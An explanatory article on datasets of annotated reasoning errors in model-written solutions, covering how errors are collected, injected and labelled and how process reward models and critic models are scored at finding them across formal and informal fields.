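# Annotated datasets of reasoning errors and how well language models find and criticise such errors across fields

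## What an annotated reasoning error is

An annotated reasoning error is a mistake that a person or program has located and marked in a written, step-by-step solution. Researchers collect these solutions into datasets that range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of entries. Large language models wrote most of the solutions, and researchers use the datasets to train and test other models to check reasoning.

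Here is an invented example. A jacket costs 80 dollars after a 20 percent discount. Can a shopper with 300 dollars buy three jackets at full price?

1. The sale price of 80 dollars is the full price less 20 percent.
2. Twenty percent of 80 dollars is 16 dollars.
3. So the full price is 80 + 16 = 96 dollars.
4. Three jackets at the full price cost 3 × 96 = 288 dollars.
5. The shopper would have 300 − 288 = 12 dollars left over.
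6. The shopper has enough. Answer: yes.

Step 3 is wrong because the shop took 20 percent off the full price, not the sale price. The full price was therefore 100 dollars, and three jackets cost 300. The shopper has exactly enough, and the answer is still right.

### The labels

Each numbered line is a *step*, a unit of the solution that a checker can judge by itself, usually a sentence or short paragraph. The coarsest label covers the whole solution. This solution is flawed because it has at least one wrong step, whether or not its final answer is correct. A finer label gives the *first error*, the earliest wrong step, which here is step 3. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives this label to 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. It counts steps from zero, so the label for the jackets solution would be 2. A solution with no wrong steps is labelled −1.

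Annotators can also rate each step separately. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and released about 800,000 of these marks as the dataset PRM800K. Step 1 would be positive and step 3 negative. Step 2 is harder to mark because its arithmetic is correct, but the problem doesn't require 20 percent of 80, and calculating it leads directly to the mistake. The neutral mark is for steps like this, which are subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea.

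The most detailed labels add an error type and a written explanation. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a dataset of reasoning about short texts, gives every step a verdict and every wrong step a category and an explanation. For step 3, the explanation might be: "adds back 20 percent of the sale price, but the discount was 20 percent of the full price."

Error types are hard to agree on. Zheng and colleagues did not ask for them. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study of physics solutions, tried them in a pilot but dropped them when about three quarters of the judgements fell into two categories. Pham and colleagues had more success with eight categories drawn from some 30,000 model-written criticisms. Their annotators' agreement was 0.75 on the category and 0.82 on the plain verdict, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

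Researchers also disagree on what makes a step wrong. Yeadon and colleagues count a step as wrong only if it commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. They don't count trying an approach and dropping it, or leaving out a proof of something plausible. Zheng and colleagues do count missing justifications if they affect the solution's validity. The same solution can therefore be sound in one dataset and flawed in another, which affects comparisons of error rates between them.

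### Why the final answer is not enough

Checking answers takes far less work than checking steps, and for many problems a program can do it. But the jacket solution would pass an answer check despite its faulty reasoning. If the shopper had 290 dollars instead, the same reasoning would still produce "yes", which would then be wrong. Whether the answer is correct depends on the budget as well as the reasoning, so only a label on the steps can distinguish a correct answer from correct reasoning.

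This happens much more often on harder problems. Among the solutions with right answers that Zheng and colleagues examined, experts found a wrong step in 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for problems from the competition dataset MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two olympiad-level collections. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), which used 146 olympiad-type problems, 80.1% of the answers were right, but human graders accepted the reasoning in only 39.7% of all solutions, so at least half of the right answers came with unsound reasoning.

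The solutions in ProcessBench came from open models from 2024, and newer models may do better. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a deliberately hard test. Of these, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer with an error in the reasoning, so about 16% of the solutions with a right answer contained an error. It is unclear how much of the drop is due to better models, because this study covers a different field and defines errors more leniently.

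Outside mathematics, the final answer may be an even poorer guide to whether the reasoning is sound. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) expected, but did not measure, a closer link between right answers and right reasoning in mathematics than elsewhere, because a wrong step in a calculation usually spoils the result. In the test set of Pham and colleagues, which has no complex arithmetic, 49.5% of the solutions with a bad step still reach the right answer. But they built that set from cases on which model judges had disagreed, so the figure does not show how often this happens in general.

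Knowing the correct answer can also make a checker look better at finding reasoning errors than it is. When Yeadon and colleagues gave eight models the correct answer along with each solution, the share of wrong-answer solutions that the models flagged rose by 0.299. For flawed solutions with right answers, the share changed by −0.083 (95% confidence interval −0.196 to 0.030), so the models showed no sign of improvement when the error was only in the reasoning.

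### Why most labels stop at the first error

Step 4 contains a *propagated error*, meaning that the step is valid in itself but builds on something wrong. It follows from step 3 and correctly multiplies 96 by three to get 288, but three jackets cost 300 dollars. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solution that finds x = 2 when x is 3 and then does the rest of the algebra correctly. They saw no clear way to call the later steps right or wrong, so they asked only for the earliest error.

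Lightman and colleagues had two further reasons for labelling only up to the first mistake. They wanted a fair comparison between training on step labels and training on final results, and labels beyond the first mistake would have given the step labels an even larger advantage in information. They also wanted to limit the labellers' work. Without an answer key, deciding whether a solution is correct already means looking for its first mistake, so marking where it occurs adds almost no work, while labelling later steps does. In the phase that produced most of PRM800K, labellers stopped at the first negative step.

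A first-error label does not record a second, unrelated mistake. If step 4 had said that 3 × 96 is 278, the label would be the same. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by linking each step to its premises, the smallest set of earlier steps that suffices to verify it. A step that is itself faulty is a "native error". If a step follows correctly from its premises but at least one of them is wrong, it is an "accumulation error", the paper's term for a propagated error. In the original example, steps 4, 5 and 6 would all be accumulation errors.

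Pham and colleagues can label every step because they ask instead whether the source text supports the claim. Steps 4 and 5 fail that test, since nothing in the problem supports 288 or 12. Step 6 arguably passes, because the problem does imply that the shopper has enough. So even in a six-line solution to a school problem, the last line can be unlabelled, marked as a propagated error or marked as correct, depending on the scheme. This helps explain why the simpler convention has lasted. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses it.

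### Checkers, and what they are for

One of the two common kinds of checker in this field is the *process reward model*, or PRM, which is trained to score each step for correctness. Lightman and colleagues trained a PRM that estimates, after each step, the probability that the step is correct. They multiplied these probabilities to score each solution, and used the scores to pick the best of many attempts at the same problem. Researchers can also use a PRM to find the first error by setting a threshold. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the first error, and counts the solution as sound if no step does. If the first three steps of the jacket solution scored 0.97, 0.88 and 0.31, this method would identify step 3 as the first error but would not explain what is wrong with it.

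A *critic* is a language model, prompted or trained, that judges a solution and describes its errors in words. Its output is easier for a person to use, but also easier to get subtly wrong, since a critic can identify the right step and give a bad reason. When a critic judges its own solution, the task is called *self-critique*. This may well be harder than judging someone else's work, because a model that undoes a 20 percent discount by adding 20 percent in step 3 is likely to accept that step when it checks the solution.

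Researchers use annotated errors to train and test these checkers. PRM800K was created for training, to show a model what a wrong step looks like. Test sets such as ProcessBench provide the right answers to compare with the checker's verdicts, and the score usually penalises false alarms as well as missed errors.

Much of the interest in testing comes from *scalable oversight*, the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Its methods include critique, in which a model points out possible flaws to a human or AI judge, and debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Most of these methods aim to help the judge find errors. In *FindTheFlaws*, a group of expert-annotated datasets, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out that studies of these methods have mostly measured whether the judge reaches the correct verdict, and much less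 often whether it found the real problem. A judge who rejects the jacket solution because it wrongly believes that 3 × 96 is not 288 gets full credit in such a study, but there is little reason to expect that judge to do well on a harder problem. To detect such mistaken objections, experimenters need solutions whose errors they already know.

### From formal to informal fields

A field is formal to the extent that a fixed procedure can settle whether a step is valid, and informal to the extent that this takes background knowledge or judgement. Symbolic logic and machine-checked proof are the most formal, because a program can accept or reject each line. Code is nearly as formal because it can be run, but a passed test covers only the inputs that someone thought to try.

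School mathematics looks as formal but is slightly less so. The arithmetic in step 3, 80 + 16 = 96, is correct. The error lies in what the words "20 percent discount" refer to, so finding it requires reading the text. Olympiad proofs are less formal still. Each could in principle be turned into a machine-checked proof, but contestants write in prose, and a grader has to decide how much they may leave out. Under one grading prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), a proof fails if it leaves a key claim unjustified or applies a theorem without verifying that its conditions hold.

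Physics problems rely on assumptions about the world as well as mathematics, and more than one assumption can be reasonable. Yeadon and colleagues dropped a question on material fatigue because its answer depended on the maximum number of load cycles, for which one million and ten million are equally standard values. Their reviewers also had trouble locating errors. Physicists produced one set of labels, and a structured exchange between two language models produced another. When both sets of labels included a step for the error, it was the same step 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance.

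Medicine relies more on knowledge from outside the solution. Whether a step from symptoms to diagnosis is sound depends on evidence about patients, much of it statistical and some of it disputed. In law, a step may depend on how to read a statute or whether an earlier case is similar enough, and competent lawyers routinely argue both sides. Philosophy is among the least formal fields. An argument's logical form may be easy to check, but philosophers usually dispute whether to accept a premise, and they have no agreed procedure for settling that.

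How much experts agree about an error is separate from how difficult the reasoning is. An olympiad proof can be too hard for nearly everyone and still contain an error that all experts accept once they see it, while experts can disagree about whether a simple moral argument contains an error at all. A fair comparison of checkers across fields has to separate difficulty from expert agreement.

### Recchia's question

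Gabriel Recchia, who is first author on *FindTheFlaws*, had earlier raised the question of how far error-finding transfers across this range in the essay *Should we just be building more datasets?* The essay is undated, but its argument is from mid-2024, with possible changes up to that October. Recchia entered it in AI Impacts' *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, which excluded work published before 2024. The competition notice on LessWrong, an online forum, set a deadline of 14 July 2024. The essay won 3,000 dollars, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, and winners could revise their texts before that announcement. A list of links below another entry, *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, dates the announcement to 28 October 2024.

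Only two of the datasets that Recchia listed at the time, PRM800K (mathematics) and a modified set of logic puzzles, marked errors in arguments that run from premises to a conclusion. Recchia proposed building many more, across fields and levels of difficulty, and testing whether training models on some fields helps them find errors in others. Recchia also warned that first-error labels may work badly outside mathematics, where a vague but sound statement can be hard to tell from a true but misleading one.

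The worry behind the proposal is that a model may be very good at finding errors in mathematics and logic yet fail on "hard problems in less structured domains like philosophy or economics". Lightman and colleagues had left open how far their results would generalise beyond mathematics, and in 2025 Recchia and colleagues still called it an open question whether results would generalise from mathematics to medicine, law, language or biology. Recchia wanted the question answered before anyone put much trust in models' self-critique on topics that people cannot evaluate well.

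## How flawed solutions are obtained and labelled

Recchia's proposal needs flawed solutions from many fields and labels that show where the errors are. Researchers can get each in several ways, but every method leaves traces in the data. A checker can learn to spot those traces, which will raise its score on a test set built the same way.

### Natural errors

The most direct way to obtain flawed solutions is to give a model problems, collect its solutions and look for mistakes, as Zheng and colleagues did for ProcessBench and Lightman and colleagues did for PRM800K. A *natural error* is one that a model or person makes while trying to solve a problem, so it is the kind a checker will have to find in practice.

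Researchers can't control which errors occur naturally, though. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *REASONINGLENS*, planted the errors in their benchmark because natural errors in long solutions are spread very unevenly across types of failure. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested how well people find mistakes in reasoning presented in six ways. It also used planted errors, because the experiment needed one mistake at a known place in each presentation.

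Natural errors also depend on which model made them. *AtomCite* (2026) tested how well Gemini, Claude and GPT check whether a cited page supports a claim. Gemini's citation errors were the hardest for all three to catch. Results on a dataset drawn from one model's solutions therefore partly reflect the kinds of errors that model makes, and the dataset may become outdated as the model does.

### Injected errors

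An *injected error* is one that somebody deliberately adds to a correct solution. Whoever changes a step knows which step changed, so labelling the error's location takes almost no extra work. A correct jacket solution would find the full price by dividing 80 by 0.8, and an injector could replace that step with "80 + 16 = 96". The injector then needs to rewrite the later steps too, because if the next line still multiplies 100 by three, a checker can notice the mismatch without understanding discounts.

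Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBENCH*, the best-known test set of this kind. They took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them, using a separate prompt for each type of flaw. They then used rules to filter out badly structured outputs. The set has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels. The average case has 13.4 steps, about two of which are wrong. The table lists the nine categories, with scores out of 100 for people and for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the strongest openly available PRM in the comparison.

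| Category | What the checker faces | Cases | People | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | a needless step | 758 | 80.2 | 50.4 |
| Non-circular logic | reasoning that loops back to an earlier step | 758 | 81.7 | 58.8 |
| Empirical soundness | a claim that contradicts established fact | 757 | 84.8 | 73.7 |
| Step consistency | two steps that conflict | 758 | 85.0 | 71.1 |
| Domain consistency | a rule that is valid elsewhere but not here | 757 | 81.3 | 72.2 |
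| Confidence invariance | a false claim made with great confidence | 757 | 86.1 | 78.6 |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | a missing condition or premise | 756 | 81.6 | 60.3 |
| Deception resistance | a subtly altered statement that looks right | 750 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Multi-solution consistency | a different but correct solution | 165 | 96.2 | 99.4 |

Sampling natural errors would probably not have produced eight groups of nearly equal size, and this balance makes weak spots visible, such as missing premises. But the categories stretch the meaning of "error". A needless step does not make a solution wrong, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, so a PRM trained to score correctness can be expected to accept it. Its score of 50.4 on redundancy is partly due to this difference in definitions.

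Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases by hand. They found the change correct and reasonable in just over 92% of them, and really different from the original in over 98%. If the sample is typical, the change is faulty in fewer than 500 of the 6,216 cases.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) put far more human labour into the same idea in *MMErroR*. They took questions with images from existing test sets, in six broad areas from mathematics to biology, and had GPT-5 write one error into each chain of reasoning. The other steps had to remain coherent, and the error had to be one of four types: misreading the image, misusing outside knowledge, misunderstanding the question, or faulty inference.

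Twenty experts (six professors and fourteen doctoral students) then spent 23 days reviewing 10,000 samples into which GPT-5 had injected errors. Three different experts inspected each sample, in three rounds. They rejected a sample if the faulty reasoning was incoherent or irrelevant, if the error type was wrong, or if the error could plausibly belong to more than one type. The three rounds left 3,929, 3,239 and 3,148 samples respectively. At least two linguists then rated the remaining samples for qualities such as coherence and how easily a reader could locate the error, which left 1,997, about a fifth of the original set.

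Shi and colleagues interpret the 2.81% loss in the third round of filtering as 97.19% agreement. That is generous, since those samples had already passed two rounds. Their pilot on 300 samples, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.796, is better evidence. The rule against ambiguous errors makes the labels clean by removing cases on which careful people would differ, and such cases are presumably common in natural reasoning. MMErroR also contains no sound reasoning chains, so it cannot be used to measure how often a checker reports an error where there is none.

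*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) includes a clean copy and three altered copies of each of 30 scientific papers. The altered copies of each paper contain twelve errors in total, of four types and at three levels of severity. Spreading the errors over three copies keeps each copy closer to a typical real paper than putting all twelve in one would.

Models tend to insert poor errors when given no guidance on what to choose. In early trials for *FLAWS* (2025), another set of altered scientific papers, they sometimes produced superficial or stylistic errors. *FLAWS* therefore had the model first list each paper's main falsifiable claims and then write errors that undermine them.

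The method of injecting errors can even change which checker scores higher. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests judges of formal proofs on errors made in five ways. Selene-1-70B, a model built for judging, was right on 96% of the cases made by Python injection but only 10% of those with long-winded wrong proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 78% of the former and 60% of the latter.

### Errors written by people, and errors that fool a model

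People can write the errors themselves. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The programmers also described each bug as if they had found it in a code review, so every error came with an explanation from the person who had inserted it. Seeing these descriptions helped raters agree about which critiques were good. Raters agreed less on unmodified code, and critics trained on that code performed worse.

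The same programmers had access to a critic model and were asked to confirm that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. The team did not strictly enforce this requirement, but it still made the bugs noticeably harder for both researchers and models to find. Recchia and colleagues used related methods in FindTheFlaws. They selected samples adversarially for some of its datasets and prompted models to introduce flaws for others. Experts reviewed the introduced flaws and sometimes rewrote them.

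Keeping only errors that a model misses is an easy way to collect difficult ones, but it makes the dataset's difficulty specific to that model. If a critic catches 90% of errors and the dataset keeps only the rest, that critic will do badly on the dataset, and may do worse than a weaker critic that misses different errors. McAleese and colleagues updated their filtering critic twice during collection, so the meaning of "hard" changed even within one dataset. Such a dataset also cannot show how common any kind of error is.

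### Whether injected errors can stand in for natural ones

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test, with discouraging results, in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained three small models on four-digit multiplication and on 4 × 4 Sudoku. They planted one to four errors in a fifth of the training solutions, and followed each error with a remark that a mistake had been made and then the correct step. To test the models, they cut solutions off right after an error and let the model continue.

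In multiplication, Gemma 3 detected 83% of the injected errors but only 20% of the errors that the same base model made naturally after training on clean solutions. In Sudoku, Qwen2.5's detection rate fell from 94% for injected errors to 8% for natural ones. Its detection rate fell less in multiplication, from 100% to 78%, but the share of errors it corrected fell from 99% to 40%.

Wu and colleagues tested whether injected errors in multiplication were poor imitations of natural ones. They collected 100 solutions with natural errors and drew 10,000 injected errors for the step where each solution went wrong. In at least 95% of cases, the identical wrong line appeared among the injected errors. They conclude that the difference lies in context, because a model makes its natural errors in particular places and training on randomly placed errors does not teach it to notice them there. However,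 the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were continuing solutions much like their own, so a separate checker might do better.

McAleese and colleagues trained their critic mostly on inserted bugs, and it remained useful on natural ones. Raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on natural errors. The critic may have fared better than the models of Wu and colleagues because it was far larger, because it checked someone else's work, or because people had written its training errors with care. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a third training experiment, in which adding injected errors to natural ones brought no significant gain.

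A test set can meet a lower standard than a training set, because it is useful even if it only ranks checkers correctly. *DataTrace* (2026) compared three OpenAI models on faults in data pipelines. The models identified the root cause of 43%, 19% and 11% of injected faults, and of 70%, 45% and 10% of real ones. The ranking was the same for both, but three models would match by chance one time in six, and there were only ten real incidents. The two sets had no fault types in common. In *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025), a method developed on corrupted reasoning still outperformed a simpler one on natural reasoning. It labelled 92% of steps correctly on logic problems, compared with 74% for the simpler method, and 86% compared with 59% on common-sense questions.

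In the citation study, checkers that saw images of the page did better than one that read plain extracted text when the errors were injected, but worse when they were natural. This reversal prompted a human audit, which found that much of the problem was in the labels. On many disputed items, the page supported only part of the claim. When partial support was counted as an error, one of the set-ups that had scored around 80% rose above 97%. Injected errors rarely raise such doubts, because whoever injects them decides what counts as an error.

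Rankings of automatic reviewers may carry over from inserted errors to real ones better than their levels of performance do. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had models insert 1,164 contradictions into machine-learning papers and tested several automatic reviewers on them. Their own system caught more than 70% of the contradictions that undermined a paper's main claim. On papers withdrawn because of real errors, it raised a concern similar to the stated reason in 26% of cases and matched that reason exactly in 16%.

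The withdrawn papers were mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, which these reviewers were not designed for, and some withdrawal notices were vague. The contradictions may also have been easy to spot. People who read 50 of them rated 34% as not fitting the surrounding text, though only 8% as obviously written by AI. In the data-pipeline study, however, the two stronger models did better on real faults than on injected ones. A score on injected errors is therefore a poor predictor of how often a checker will succeed in practice.

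### Labels from people

The guidelines given to human annotators can change which step they label as the first error. Zeng and colleagues define a step as bad if it is incorrect, unverifiable or irrelevant. An annotator who applied that definition strictly would mark step 2 of the jacket solution, a correct but needless calculation, but under most other guidelines they would mark step 3.

The next safeguard is to have several people label each solution. When they disagree, a project can *adjudicate*, letting another expert or a discussion settle the label, or it can discard the case. Adjudication keeps difficult cases, but the single label may hide real doubt. Discarding them makes the labels cleaner and the dataset easier. A project can also record the disagreement, as in the citation audit, where annotators remained split on 50 items.

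Annotation is slow, and even careful annotators miss errors. In a study by McAleese and colleagues, programmers took a median of about fifty minutes to review one piece of code and caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than the models did. According to Zeng and colleagues, even PRM800K has an estimated label accuracy of only about 80%.

### Labels from roll-outs

For problems with a known answer, a program can label steps without any human reader. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, did this with *Monte Carlo roll-outs*. They cut a solution off after a given step and have a model, the completer, finish it several times. The step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer:

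score of step *i* = (continuations from step *i* that end in the right answer) ÷ *N*

Here *N* is the number of continuations. This share is the soft label. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step and trained on hard labels for about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to competition problems.

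The method measures whether a step leads to the right answer, which can differ from whether the step is right. In the jacket solution, the wrong step 3 puts the full price at 96 dollars. All eight continuations then reach a total of 288 dollars and answer "yes", which is correct, so the wrong step scores 8/8 = 1. In a correct solution, the same step gives a full price of 100 dollars, which makes the total exactly 300. If six of a weak completer's eight continuations treat this as too much for a shopper with 300 dollars, the correct step scores only 2/8 = 0.25. The hard label accepts both steps, but it would have marked the correct step as wrong if the other two continuations had also failed.

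Sampling more continuations makes a hard label more likely to pass a wrong step, because the label passes a step if at least one continuation succeeds. If one continuation in ten recovers from a wrong step, the chance that the step passes is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% with four continuations and 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57% with eight. With fewer continuations, however, more correct but difficult steps fail. Wang and colleagues saw the effect of adding continuations when they compared hard labels with their own hand labels for 160 steps. The two matched 86% of the time with four continuations, and less often with more.

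In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared the main sources of labels by training the same kind of PRM on each. They used roll-outs and the judge model to label the same solutions, and took the human labels from PRM800K. The scores measure how well each PRM finds the first error in ProcessBench, and combine accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions.

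| Source of labels | Training solutions | Grade school | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll-outs | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Roll-outs gave the best labels for grade-school problems and by far the worst for olympiad problems, where right answers with faulty reasoning are common. When the task was to pick the best of eight solutions, judged by final answer, the order of the averages reversed, with 65.9 for roll-outs, 65.3 for the judge and 64.9 for people. These differences are small, but they fit Zhang and colleagues' explanation that roll-outs teach a model to predict success. This also helps explain why Wang and colleagues, who tested their PRM by picking solutions, found their labels better than PRM800K.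 Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, make the same criticism of roll-outs.

Some of these weaknesses have partial remedies. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the computation with a binary search. The completer starts from the middle of the solution. If any continuation succeeds, the search moves to the second half; otherwise it moves to the first. A 16-step solution therefore needs about four rounds of roll-outs instead of 16. *SCAN* (2025) addresses both computation and noise. Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions for which the roll-outs and a judge model agreed on where the error was. That left about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

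### Labels from a judge model

A judge model reads the solution and identifies the first wrong step, much as a human annotator would. Zeng and colleagues used one to build MMLU-Pro-CoT-Train, which they describe as the first open dataset of step labels across many domains. They drew 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects including law, history and physics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each. The larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, given the correct answer and definitions of good, acceptable and bad steps, labelled the 84,098 solutions that remained after filtering. It found no error in 36,935 solutions and at least one in 47,163. Zeng and colleagues dropped every step after the first error.

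They then checked 90 solutions by hand. They agreed with the judge on 83% of those it had marked sound and 70% of those it had marked flawed. From this, they estimate that about 75% of the dataset is correctly labelled. Only 30 of the checked solutions had been marked sound, so the 95% interval around 83% is wide, from roughly 66% to 93%.

Removing both the definitions and the correct answer from the prompt lowered agreement from 83% to 7% on solutions first marked sound, but only from 70% to 62% on those first marked flawed. Without this information, the judge evidently found fault with nearly everything.

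The test removed both the answer key and the definitions, so it does not show that a judge model is useless without an answer key. Other evidence suggests that much of the effect came from removing the definitions, or from the wording of the prompt more generally. ProcessBench gives judges no answer key, yet Zhang and colleagues found that a similar model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, still accepted between 83% and 97% of the benchmark's sound solutions, though these were all in mathematics. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested judges on reasoning about images. With a generic prompt, the judges detected 31% of injected omissions. A prompt that listed the types of error raised this to 79% with the same 20% rate of false alarms. With a prompt aimed specifically at omissions, they detected 90% but also flagged half of the sound chains.

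### Fields with no reference answer

This matters most in fields such as philosophy, where researchers can define a bad step but often have no agreed answer to put in the prompt. Without an agreed answer, roll-outs are impossible because there is nothing to compare the continuations with. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, points out that roll-outs remove the need for a human annotator but still depend on the final answer.

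A multiple-choice key is only a partial substitute. If a completer guesses among four options, at least one of eight continuations will be right 90% of the time, so hard labelling will mark almost any step as correct. A judge that knows the answer may simply be sorting solutions by whether their final answer is right. The physics study by Yeadon and colleagues suggests this, since the answer key helped their models with wrong answers but showed no sign of helping with faulty reasoning behind right ones.

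A judge model can still work without an answer key if it is strong enough. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a step checker without labels, and this checker beat a judge-model baseline by 8 to 14 points on ProcessBench. But the method relies on the underlying model's ability to evaluate reasoning, and success in mathematics does not show that this ability is good enough in law or ethics. Solvers and planners can compute exact labels, but only for problems stated formally.

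Injecting errors is another way to label flaws when there is no reference answer, because the injector knows what changed. A dataset builder could take a good argument about economic policy, remove a premise it needs, and record the gap. The original argument must be sound, though, and in these fields someone still has to judge whether it is.

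## How error detection is scored

Researchers can use a labelled solution to test a checker on three tasks. In *detection*, the checker only classifies the solution as flawed or not. In *location*, it identifies a wrong step, usually the first. In *explanation*, it describes what is wrong with that step.

A checker can correctly detect that a solution contains an error but name the wrong step. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of mistake, but most scores do not. Under ProcessBench's rules, a checker that rejects the jacket solution but names step 4 instead of step 3 gets no more credit than one that accepts the solution.

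Scores depend greatly on the task. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 checkers on 200 model-written solutions to olympiad-level problems. GPT-5 scored 89.5 out of 100 for telling flawed solutions from sound ones, 85.8 for judging every step and 69.7 for finding the first error. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 73.4, 60.4 and 39.3 on the same tasks.

### The F1 score

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, favours a checker that usually gives the more common verdict. In *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), where errors were rare, a model reached 83.8% accuracy largely by predicting "no error". When it reasoned before answering, it detected errors better, but its accuracy fell to 77.4%.

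Zheng and colleagues avoid this by calculating two accuracies. The first, *a*, is the share of flawed solutions in which the checker names exactly the right first error. The second, *b*, is the share of sound solutions that it accepts. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2*ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

F1 is the harmonic mean of *a* and *b*, which stays close to the lower number, so a checker can't make up for missed errors by accepting nearly everything. A checker that calls every solution sound has *a* = 0 and *b* = 100, so its F1 is 0, although its plain average is 50. A checker that scores 30% on flawed solutions and 90% on sound ones has an F1 of 2 × 30 × 90 ÷ 120 = 45 and a plain average of 60. Llama-3.3-70B came close to accepting everything on Hard2Verify. For finding the first error, its plain average was 49.4 and its F1 was 2.5, which implies about 1% on one kind of solution and 98%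 on the other.

F1 does not show which of the two accuracies is low. A checker that is 90% accurate on flawed solutions and 30% accurate on sound ones also scores 45, but it would give its users false alarms on 70% of sound solutions.

Papers also use "F1" for different formulas. In statistics it usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and Recchia and colleagues use this version in FindTheFlaws, counting sound solutions as the positive class. Precision is then the share of accepted solutions that are sound, and recall is the share of sound solutions that the checker accepts. On their science questions, where half the solutions are flawed, a checker that accepts everything would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 96% of the flawed solutions but accepted only 38% of the sound ones, and its F1 was 0.53. Zheng and colleagues' formula,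 which combines the accuracies on flawed and sound solutions, would give Claude 0.54 and the checker that accepts everything 0. *MPBench* (2025) uses a weighted sum of one F1 for correct steps and one for wrong steps.

Small test sets make scores less certain. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested single models on 200 Hard2Verify solutions, and the 95% confidence intervals ranged from about ±3 to ±7 points. A five-point gap between two models on this test may be due to chance.

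### The effect of solution length

A checker that guesses blindly at the first error in a solution with *n* steps has a 1 ÷ (*n* + 1) chance of being right, because it can also answer "no error". *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that solutions average 7.1 steps in ProcessBench and 13.7 in its own dataset of scientific and logical reasoning. At these average lengths, the chance of a correct guess is about one in eight for ProcessBench and one in fifteen for LSR-Ben. Within LSR-Ben, the average ranges from 8.0 steps for mixed logic problems to 21.1 for deductive ones.

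Solution length also affects the scores of checkers that don't guess. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, each independently of the others. It will accept a sound 7-step solution 70% of the time (0.95⁷) but a sound 14-step solution only 49% of the time (0.95¹⁴), even though it judges single steps equally well in both. A lower score on LSR-Ben than on ProcessBench may therefore be partly due to longer solutions, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

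A checker can also do better than random guessing without understanding the reasoning. Zheng and colleagues found that a large share of first errors come early, and that flawed solutions usually have more steps than sound ones. The number of steps depends partly on formatting, because both Zheng's team and Sun's used a language model to redivide the solutions into steps. Merging neighbouring steps would make the first error easier to guess, even with the reasoning unchanged.

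### Thresholds

A PRM's verdict depends on the threshold below which a step counts as wrong. With the earlier scores for the jacket solution (0.97, 0.88 and 0.31), a threshold of 0.5 correctly identifies step 3 as the error. A threshold of 0.3 misses it, and a threshold of 0.9 flags step 2 as the first error, although the arithmetic there is correct.

Raising the threshold therefore helps up to a point and then hurts. In *FreePRM* (2025), accuracy on sound solutions fell gradually as the threshold rose, while accuracy on flawed solutions rose at first and then dropped sharply. Such a drop would be expected once a PRM starts flagging correct steps that come before the real error. The best threshold was 0.9, whereas *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* uses 0.5 for a different PRM.

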